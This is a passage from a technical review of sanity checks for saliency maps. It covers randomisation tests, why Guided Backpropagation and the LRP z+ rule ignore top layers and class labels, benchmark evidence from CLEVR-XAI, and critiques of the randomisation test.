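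The correction weakens the claim that the method does not use the model at all, but the map still stays the same when the top layers are random. This failure is more important because the top layers combine the features that the lower layers detect into a score for each class. A map that does not depend on these layers cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. *When Explanations Lie* reproduced this failure on VGG-16 with correct code and found that most LRP rules fail in a similar way. It also cites a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018), which indicates that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input instead of explaining the decision.

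One of the original examples should be treated with more caution. Adebayo and colleagues showed two Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray, one from a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones and one from that network with completely random weights. They described the maps as virtually indistinguishable. The bug may have contributed to such a close match, since even the lowest layers were random.

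### Object detectors

An object detector predicts a class and a bounding box for each object it finds in an image. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to these models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They explained the class scores and box coordinates of three detectors using Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad versions of both.

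For the weight test, they examined 15 detections and scored the maps by eye on six criteria. For example, a combination of detector and method gained a point if the texture of the map changed after randomisation, and lost one if the new map looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7, including a bonus point. The SmoothGrad versions of the methods got the same scores as the plain ones.

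| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The table only partly supports this, because the choice of method made a large difference for Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation scored perfectly on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector contains no ReLUs. Without them, the method never discards a negative signal and acts like a plain gradient. This suggests that its changed rule at the ReLUs causes its failures elsewhere.

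A high SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation can come from an artefact of the architecture. With Faster R-CNN, the Guided Backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, which raised the SSIM even though the pattern's centre had moved across the image.

The study ran the label test only on an SSD detector trained to find rubbish in underwater sonar images. For the comparison model, it randomised the class labels and added noise to the box positions. All the methods passed, although for some objects only the intensity and texture of the map changed. The study says in one place that every method passes the weight test, and in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. It also says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but it reports no label test for that detector. Its most secure finding is that a method's result on one architecture may not carry over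 to another.

### Vision transformers

Two studies from 2025 found that the maps they proposed for transformers passed the weight test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the linear layers in the attention modules of DeiT-small, a standard vision transformer, from the top down. The maps degraded, though this was judged by eye. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie tested a modified transformer in which each class score is a sum of contributions from image patches, and these contributions form the map. Randomising the classification layer brought the absolute values of the map's rank and Pearson correlations with the original below 0.5, after which they levelled off.

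The design partly guarantees the second result, because the classification layer's weights enter each patch's contribution directly. The result provides little evidence about attribution methods for ordinary transformers. The modification also reduces accuracy. The larger version classified 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for the standard model DeiT-B.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five methods, among them gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They used ordinary networks, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. They randomised ten layers chosen at random and measured the change in the explanation as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the original and new maps. The change was moderate to high for all five methods. It was larger for ResNet-101 than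 for ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM, although ten layers are a much smaller share of the deeper network. For the transformers, the smaller model's maps usually changed more. Because the layers were chosen at random, this version of the test cannot show whether a method is insensitive to the top layers in particular, as Guided Backpropagation is.

Other transformer maps keep much of their structure. *Playing the network backward* reports that, for a version of the αβ rule on ViT-B/16, the map after full randomisation still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested. The paper also describes the rule as a probability distribution over the paths that relevance takes through the network, and measures how far this distribution moves. The distance rose to nearly the level found for fully random models. The backward calculation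 had therefore changed almost completely, even though the map still partly resembled the original. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test, since users see only the map.

The choice of measure can also decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the maps that a medical image transformer produces as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores, because they all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the maps $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ rank their two patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

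The reverse can happen too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and tested a variant of LRP. The rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and the HOG correlation at about 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A change in the size of the scores could lower SSIM like this without changing the pixel ranking. An experimenter who reported only SSIM might therefore pass a method whose pixel ranking had not changed.

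### Random networks as a control for other tools

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models got similar scores for how easily an automated system could interpret them. They recommend routinely using a random network as a control, since a high score alone does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

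## Why do some LRP rules ignore the later layers of a network?

Like Guided Backpropagation, the z+ rule produces maps that hardly change when random numbers replace the weights of a network's top layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) attributes this to the rule averaging relevance at every layer, so that after enough layers the result is nearly the same whichever output it started from. Yet on a benchmark with known right answers, z+ maps located the relevant object better than most other maps, so researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters.

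### Which methods gave every class the same map?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested eight families of methods that pass a score backward through a network: LRP, deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), Excitation Backpropagation, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad. Excitation Backpropagation is equivalent to using the z+ rule in every layer. Like Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet discards negative signals on the backward pass, but it ignores whether a neuron was active. RectGrad keeps only the strongest signals, here the top 2%.

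The experiments used 200 images and three networks: a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test randomised the layers from the top down. The other kept the network unchanged and explained a random class instead of the correct one. Both tests compared the maps using SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps. Because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole z+ map, the tests also compared each map with its inverted version and kept the higher value.

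For most methods, though not DeepLIFT or LRP-0, the SSIM stayed close to 1 in both tests, even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomised. For the methods that responded to a change of class, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by about 0.0004 after both were scaled from 0 to 1.

Other researchers had already noticed that LRP maps barely depend on the class. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) computed LRP maps for the three most likely classes for photographs on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using the z+ rule above the first layer. The three maps were almost identical to each other and to a fourth map that explained ten randomly chosen classes together.

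Gu and colleagues first ruled out the error of the first-order Taylor expansion as the cause, by proving that higher-order terms lead to the same rules. They then attributed the problem to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same whichever class is being explained. An inactive ReLU neuron gets no relevance, and in each small area covered by a max-pooling layer, only the neuron with the largest value gets any.

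*When Explanations Lie* rejects the explanation that the pattern of active neurons forces the maps to be the same for every class. The pattern limits where relevance can go, but LRP-0 sends relevance through the same active neurons, and its maps do change with the class.

### How the z+ rule loses track of the output

Once the input is fixed, each layer divides relevance in fixed shares, so each backward step is a matrix multiplication. For the z+ rule,

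$$R^{(l-1)} = Z_l R^{(l)}, \qquad (Z_l)_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+}.$$

Column $k$ of $Z_l$ contains the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to each neuron in the layer below. Under the z+ rule, these shares are never negative and sum to 1. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) uses the same matrix form for LRP in general and calls a method relevance conserving if every column sums to 1. Other rules can satisfy this condition with some negative entries.

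The map for a network with $n$ layers is

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R^{(n)},$$

where $R^{(n)}$ is zero everywhere except at the explained output. Choosing a different class changes only this last vector.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. The matrix for each layer is then

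$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows how one unit of relevance moves down from each output. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

| Layers passed | Starting from output 1 | Starting from output 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.84 |
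| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |

After one layer, the maps for the two outputs still give more relevance to different neurons, but after four they are almost the same. The difference between them shrinks to 30% of its previous size at each layer, from 0.3 after one layer to 0.0081 after four.

Some LRP rules ignore the later layers because these rules make every neuron's map a weighted average of the maps of the neurons below it. Averages of the same few maps resemble one another more than the original maps do, so the maps become more alike with each layer.

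Changing the top layer has little effect for the same reason. If output 1 sent 10% and 90% of its relevance to the two neurons below instead of 70% and 30%, its map would change only from $(0.575, 0.425)$ to $(0.559, 0.441)$.

With more layers, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix can be written as $c\gamma^\top$, where $\gamma$ holds the multiples. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

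$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c,$$

which is $c$ times a single number. The output can therefore affect only the size and sign of the whole map. Programs usually rescale maps before displaying them, so a viewer does not see the size either.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove that the product of an infinite sequence of matrices converges to rank one under these conditions:

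- No matrix has a negative entry, and the sizes of the matrices stay below some limit.
- The matrices approach a limit as the sequence continues.
- The limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other.

The main step of the proof shows that the maps of any two neurons can't be further apart than the furthest-apart maps in the layer below. Let $v_i$ be the lower neurons' maps, scaled to length 1, and let $s$ be the smallest cosine between any two of them. Two neurons in the next layer up have maps $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$, where no $a_i$ or $b_j$ is negative. The cosine between these maps is

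$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i \rVert\, \lVert \sum_j b_j v_j \rVert} \;\geq\; \frac{s \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j}{\sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j} = s.$$

The smallest cosine therefore never falls as layers are added. The rest of the proof shows that it rises to 1 unless the limit has one of the excluded forms.

This argument fails if shares can be negative. For example, LRP-0 could give a layer the columns $(2, -1)$ and $(3, -2)$, each of which sums to 1. Applying this matrix twice gives back the original vector, so after four such layers the two outputs would still have the maps $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

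The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, its columns were identical up to rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

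#### Why convolutions slow it down

A neuron in a fully connected layer can pass relevance to every neuron in the layer below, but a convolutional neuron passes it only to a small patch. If two neurons' patches don't overlap, they pass relevance to none of the same neurons, so their columns are at right angles, which is one of the excluded cases.

With 1 × 1 convolutions, patches at different positions never overlap, so the shares converge separately at each position and relevance cannot move from one part of the image to another. With 3 × 3 convolutions, neighbouring patches overlap, so the whole map converges, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions connect nearly all of them.

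This may explain why Montavon and colleagues advised using few fully connected layers. Sixt and Landgraf quote them as reasoning that relevance could otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept.

### Measuring the convergence

To see where a method loses information, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence:

1. Choose a layer and replace its relevance with a vector of random numbers.
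2. Pass this vector backward to the input with the method's usual rules.
3. Repeat with a second random vector.
4. At every layer on the way down, compute the cosine similarity between the two results.

If the similarity approaches 1, the method discards the upper layers' contribution. In convolutional layers, the test computed the similarity separately at each position. It used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, for a total of 1,000 backward passes.

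The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so convergence does not require a very deep network.

Having some negative shares is not enough to prevent convergence. The αβ rule has them, but it still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it kept more information from the upper layers of VGG-16, but its maps were noisier, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The γ rule approaches the z+ rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same problem.

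PatternAttribution also converged, although more slowly. The theorem does not cover it, because its matrices can have negative entries. The evidence for its convergence is an analysis of how its matrices line up from layer to layer, based on a single set of learned patterns.

#### Why DeepLIFT escapes

The tested version of DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative relevance, but a negative weight turns negative relevance from the layer above into positive relevance in the layer below, and vice versa. A layer can therefore cancel part of what another layer passed down, which cannot happen in an average with only positive shares.

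Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested this explanation by propagating positive and negative relevance separately, with no exchange between them. The altered method converged, as they had predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they changed nothing else.

### Why Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the image

The rank-one theorem does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals and so does not multiply fixed matrices. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) give a separate explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*: the method partly reconstructs the input image.

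The argument starts with a random network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. For a single patch of the image, a random filter is active if its weights correlate positively with the patch, so the average of the active filters looks like the patch. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer.

For a plain gradient, these output weights are positive and negative equally often, so the filters mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so it adds up only the active filters with positive weights and recovers the patch. Doing this for every patch recovers the image, whichever class the output represents.

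The averaging works only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the "patch" is the entire image, so the network would need far more neurons. Their experiments were consistent with this, as a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture of a tabby cat than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

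Training changes how much of the image appears in the attribution map. The early filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. In VGG-16, the map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random, as long as the convolutional layers were trained. This fits the corrected results of Adebayo and colleagues.

Nie and colleagues tested class sensitivity directly in two more experiments. They first measured the distance between the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

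### Can contrastive or composite LRP repair the fault?

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts what the maps of different classes have in common. It computes one map $R$ for the class of interest and another, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "not zebra". The opposite can be all the other classes, which share the same starting relevance equally, or the same class with its last-layer weights negated. The final map keeps only the positive differences:

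$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

In the four-layer example, the map for output 1 minus the map for output 2 is about $(0.008, -0.008)$. Contrastive LRP therefore gives $(0.008, 0)$ for output 1 and $(0, 0.008)$ for output 2. After rescaling, these two maps look completely different, although they come from less than 1% of the relevance.

The subtraction makes the map class-sensitive, and Gu and colleagues report that it did better than ordinary LRP in one test of locating objects and one of removing features. But the original maps still converge, so each additional layer leaves a smaller difference to magnify, until rounding errors dominate. The scores also no longer sum to the output, because $R$ and $R_{\text{dual}}$ have the same total.

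The subtraction can also remove relevance that belongs in the map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example of a small network in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a relevant neuron's score to zero, so the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation does the subtraction in the final layer instead, which introduces negative shares there. *When Explanations Lie* notes that adding more fully connected layers below that layer would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

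Composite LRP uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top, where the z+ rule would converge fastest, and the z+ or αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the resulting maps change with the class. However, the convolutional layers produce a nearly fixed pattern at each position, which the upper layers can only make stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, changing the class can only adjust the brightness of the map on an 8 × 8 grid.

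That may be enough to show whether a network used the cat or the dog in a picture, but not which details of the dog's face mattered, because the fine detail would be much the same for any class. On ResNet-50, even the coarse adjustment mostly fails, because the final averaging layer gives every position the same starting vector and the later convolutional layers then mix relevance across the small grid.

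### Can an insensitive map still find the right object?

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, tests the z+ rule on a task where the relevant part of the image is known. A network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. If the question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good map should highlight that sphere. The background is the same plain surface in every picture, so it contains no information about the answer.

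The benchmark has 39,761 questions that are each about a single object. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that lies on this object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K top-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table gives averages over the questions that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
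|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with zᴮ for the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

This nearly reverses the results of the randomisation test, which gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Composite rules did no better than the z+ rule, and using LRP-ε throughout the network did very poorly. Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself, so a user without known answers may get lower figures. But every method had this advantage, and LRP's lead over plain gradients is so large that tuning is unlikely to explain it.

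Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might matter only in very deep networks, since theirs had 12 layers. They also argued that class sensitivity may be an overstated goal for ordinary image classifiers. These networks detect all the important features in an image and combine them into class scores only in the last layer, so similar maps for different classes should not be surprising.

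This argument explains why different classes might draw on the same regions, but not why the scores should be the same. A feature with a positive weight for "cat" and a negative one for "dog" supports the first class and counts against the second. A map that gives the feature the same score for both classes shows what the network detected, but not how the detection affected each class's output.

#### Changing the question and changing the answer

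Sixt and Landgraf replicated the experiment in 2022 with a network that reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original network's 93.3%. They computed 1,000 z+ maps for the correct answer and compared them with maps for an incorrect answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". They also computed maps for a different question about the same picture.

The map highlighted different objects when the question changed, but looked the same when the answer changed. Most pixels barely changed in either comparison, but about ten times as many went from one extreme to the other when the question changed as when the answer did.

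The network's design explains the contrast. It divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of positions, and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair before the later layers process them. The question therefore affects the activations, from which the z+ rule computes its shares. In the matrix description, a new question changes the matrices $Z_l$, while a new answer changes only the starting vector $R^{(n)}$, whose influence the matrix product removes.

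Both results can therefore be correct. The benchmark shows that z+ maps can highlight the object the network used, and the replication shows that the maps do not depend on which answer is being explained. The original benchmark could not have revealed this, because it included only explanations of the answers the network gave.

In practice, a user may mistake the map for an explanation of the network's answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the map would stay the same if someone retrained the last layers for a new task, or altered the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". In other cases the weakness may do little harm. *When Explanations Lie* gives the example of finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features may be enough and no evidence for a competing class interferes.

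The replication is an imperfect test of class sensitivity, though. Evidence for "cube" and "sphere" would lie mostly on the same object, so even a faithful method might highlight the same place for both answers. A stronger test would use classes whose evidence must lie in different places.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) divides the input into a grid and connects each classification output to only one cell, so the other cells cannot affect that output. It then inserts an extra linear layer that leaves the network's function unchanged. On VGG19, adding this layer made the z+ rule move nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells.

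The z+ rule sends most of the relevance to a new neuron that collects positive signals from those cells. Since the outputs are unchanged, negative contributions elsewhere must cancel this neuron's effect, but the rule ignores them. A single added layer causes this failure, rather than gradual convergence, so it can also occur in a shallow network.

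## Can the randomisation test reject a good method or pass a useless one?

The randomisation test can reject a good method and pass a useless one. A map of pure noise passes easily. A method that closely reflects the network can fail, either because the randomisation leaves part of the network intact or because the experimenter dropped the signs of the scores before comparing the maps. Critics raised these problems between 2018 and 2022, and the most detailed critique came from a group that includes several of LRP's developers. These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but don't explain why some LRP maps stay the same when the explained class changes.

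### Signs and black pixels

The first objection concerned an early workshop paper on the test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. In a note on the paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to develop, and attributed the result to two choices in the analysis.

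One choice was to take the absolute value of every score. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and averaged the results over 50 images. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to zero.

The other choice was to include the black pixels, which all score zero because the baseline is black. Suppose a fraction $k$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then about

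$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1 - k)^2}.$$

Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, so even two unrelated networks produce maps with a correlation of 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the same images by pairs of unrelated random vectors. The products had an average correlation of 0.424, so two unrelated networks would produce a value near 0.4.

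Adebayo and colleagues took up this criticism in their main study, which reports both signed and absolute correlations. The failure on absolute values still matters to anyone who views heatmaps without signs, because those heatmaps do look alike before and after randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their pictures, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomisation went on. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. Their point about signs does little to defend the z+ rule, which gives no negative scores when the output is positive.

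### Does the task decide the result?

A picture of a single digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even if the attribution method describes both correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) calls the task a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that ImageNet has the same problem, since most of its photographs show one centred object.

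They designed three tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network identified the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image combined a picture from one group of five classes, such as espresso, with one from another group, such as baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

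Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. On the pairs, for example, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients also passed. An edge detector would still fail on these images because it would outline both objects for every network.

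These results, which Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores everything the network has learned. They do not address its insensitivity to the top layers, because the comparisons were with completely random networks or networks trained for another purpose. A network trained to recognise shapes can learn lower-layer filters that respond weakly to digits, and a map could reflect those filters without using the top layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods, since both methods pass on suitable tasks.

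The test's result also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by $x - x'$. On the image network Inception, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third stage of randomisation, while the standard maps still resembled the image and had about twice the SSIM. On BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomised. For each word, the method sums the scores of all entries in BERT's vector. Positive and negative scores cancel, so little of the input's structure remains.

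Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but they compared the image maps mainly by SSIM and the text maps by cosine similarity. Rank correlation for the image maps fell to nearly zero once the last layer was random, both with and without multiplication by the input. Part of the contrast between images and text may therefore come from the choice of measure. Their advice to compute both versions of the map is still useful, since the difference shows how much of the pattern comes from the input alone.

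### The gap between randomisation and occlusion

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For the randomisation test, they replaced the weights from the top layer down and measured SSIM. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 image regions with the highest average scores, one at a time, with the same regions from a blurred copy. They recorded how fast the network's confidence in the class fell.

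The randomisation and occlusion tests gave nearly opposite results. Under randomisation, the maps from LRP and Guided Backpropagation changed less than those from gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which counts against LRP and Guided Backpropagation. Under occlusion, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than the other three methods. Binder and colleagues found two causes in the randomisation test. Its similarity measure gives noisy maps better scores, and randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged.

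### Why random noise scores best

A low SSIM counts as a good result in the randomisation test. In the formula for SSIM, the covariance between the two maps appears only once, in the numerator of the second fraction. Binder and colleagues hold the averages and variances of the two maps fixed and assume that the covariance is not negative. The size of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero. Random noise achieves this, because a fresh random map is unrelated to any other map. The first fraction is never larger than 1, so the minimum is at most

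$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps and $C_2$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the bound is about 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so changing to one of those measures would not solve the problem.

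Adding noise to a method's maps can improve its test result even if the original signal remains. Suppose a method draws the same outline of a bird before and after randomisation, so the correlation is 1 and the method fails. Adding independent noise with three times the outline's variance to each map lowers the correlation to $1/(1 + 3) = 0.25$. The method now looks sensitive to the weights, although it uses them no more than before.

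This matters because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between nearby inputs that they statistically resemble noise. Gradient × input has the same problem, and integrated gradients has it to a lesser degree. The theorem shows only that noise could explain these methods' good results, because a gradient map that really depended on the top layers would also be uncorrelated with the map after randomisation.

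### What survives when the top layers are random

The other cause is the network itself, $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where the lower layers $\phi$ keep their trained weights and the upper layers $g$ become random. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a faithful map should stay partly the same.

If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful method must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrated this with LRP maps from VGG-16, using five sets of random weights above layer 12. The surface of a lake, a person's skin and the grass around a golf ball were irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish kept its relevance. A map of the total activation at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern.

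*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a 2025 paper on a different attribution method, reports a similar result from the randomisation test on a photograph of a sea lion. The animal's shape disappeared from the map before the edges did, because the layers that detect edges kept their weights for longer.

**Skip connections preserve part of the output.** Networks such as ResNet contain connections that copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. Randomising the layer leaves this copy intact. The function is then approximately

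$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta$. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed either, because most of the relevance had travelled through the skip connection.

**Strong activations tend to stay influential.** Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

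$$P = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right).$$

If there are as many weak activations as strong ones, and the weak ones are five times weaker, this probability is about 6%. It rises to 25% if there are 25 times as many weak activations as strong ones. The activations that Binder and colleagues measured in their three networks also gave low probabilities, partly because many activations in a ReLU network are zero.

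When two inputs both contribute positively to a neuron and affect nothing else, gradient × input, Shapley values and the αβ rule provably never give the smaller contribution the larger absolute score. A plain gradient can do so. For example, if one input has the value 5 and the weight 1, and another has the value 1 and the weight 2, the first contributes more but the second has the larger gradient. After randomisation, methods that take account of the activations should therefore produce maps closer to the originals than the gradient does, even when they describe the random network correctly.

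The first and third arguments explain why scores keep their size and location, but not why they would keep their signs. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong activation may count for the class in one network and against it in another. A faithful signed map should show this difference. The argument about skip connections does cover signs, but the experiment randomised only one convolutional layer at a time and left the layer that computes the class scores intact. Randomising that layer immediately reduces accuracy to chance. The activations below it stay the same, but a map meant to explain why the network chose "fish" should change.

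### A yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They conclude that the similarity score should be used only as a binary test of whether randomisation affects the explanation, and "not to discriminate between two methods that pass the randomization test". In the conference version, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) shortened this to a warning against using the score to discriminate between methods at all. They also advise researchers to combine several kinds of test.

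The conclusion about rankings is well supported, since a ranking that can place pure noise first does not measure quality. In the yes-or-no version, almost every method passes if any change in the map counts, so a useful check needs a threshold for how much the map should change. The three arguments imply that this threshold depends on the network and the image.

Noise can make a useless method pass, but it can't make a good one fail, because it only lowers the similarity. Activations that survive randomisation can cause the opposite error, so a defence of a method that failed has to rely on them. Sarpong and Commey give the test a similarly limited role in their reporting checklist. They ask authors to report at least one randomisation check alongside measures of faithfulness and stability, and they advise against using a largely insensitive method as the only support for strong claims about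 a model's reasoning.

### Does the critique cover maps that ignore the class?

Binder and colleagues don't test what happens when the network stays the same and only the explained class changes. Their arguments only partly apply to that case. The lower layers are the same for every class, so a pixel that doesn't affect their output should be irrelevant to every class, and some similarity between the maps for different classes is legitimate.

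However, this does not explain nearly identical maps, because the same strong activation can support one class and count against another. *When Explanations Lie* also found that z+ maps converge in trained networks whose weights had not been randomised, so objections to randomisation do not apply to that result.

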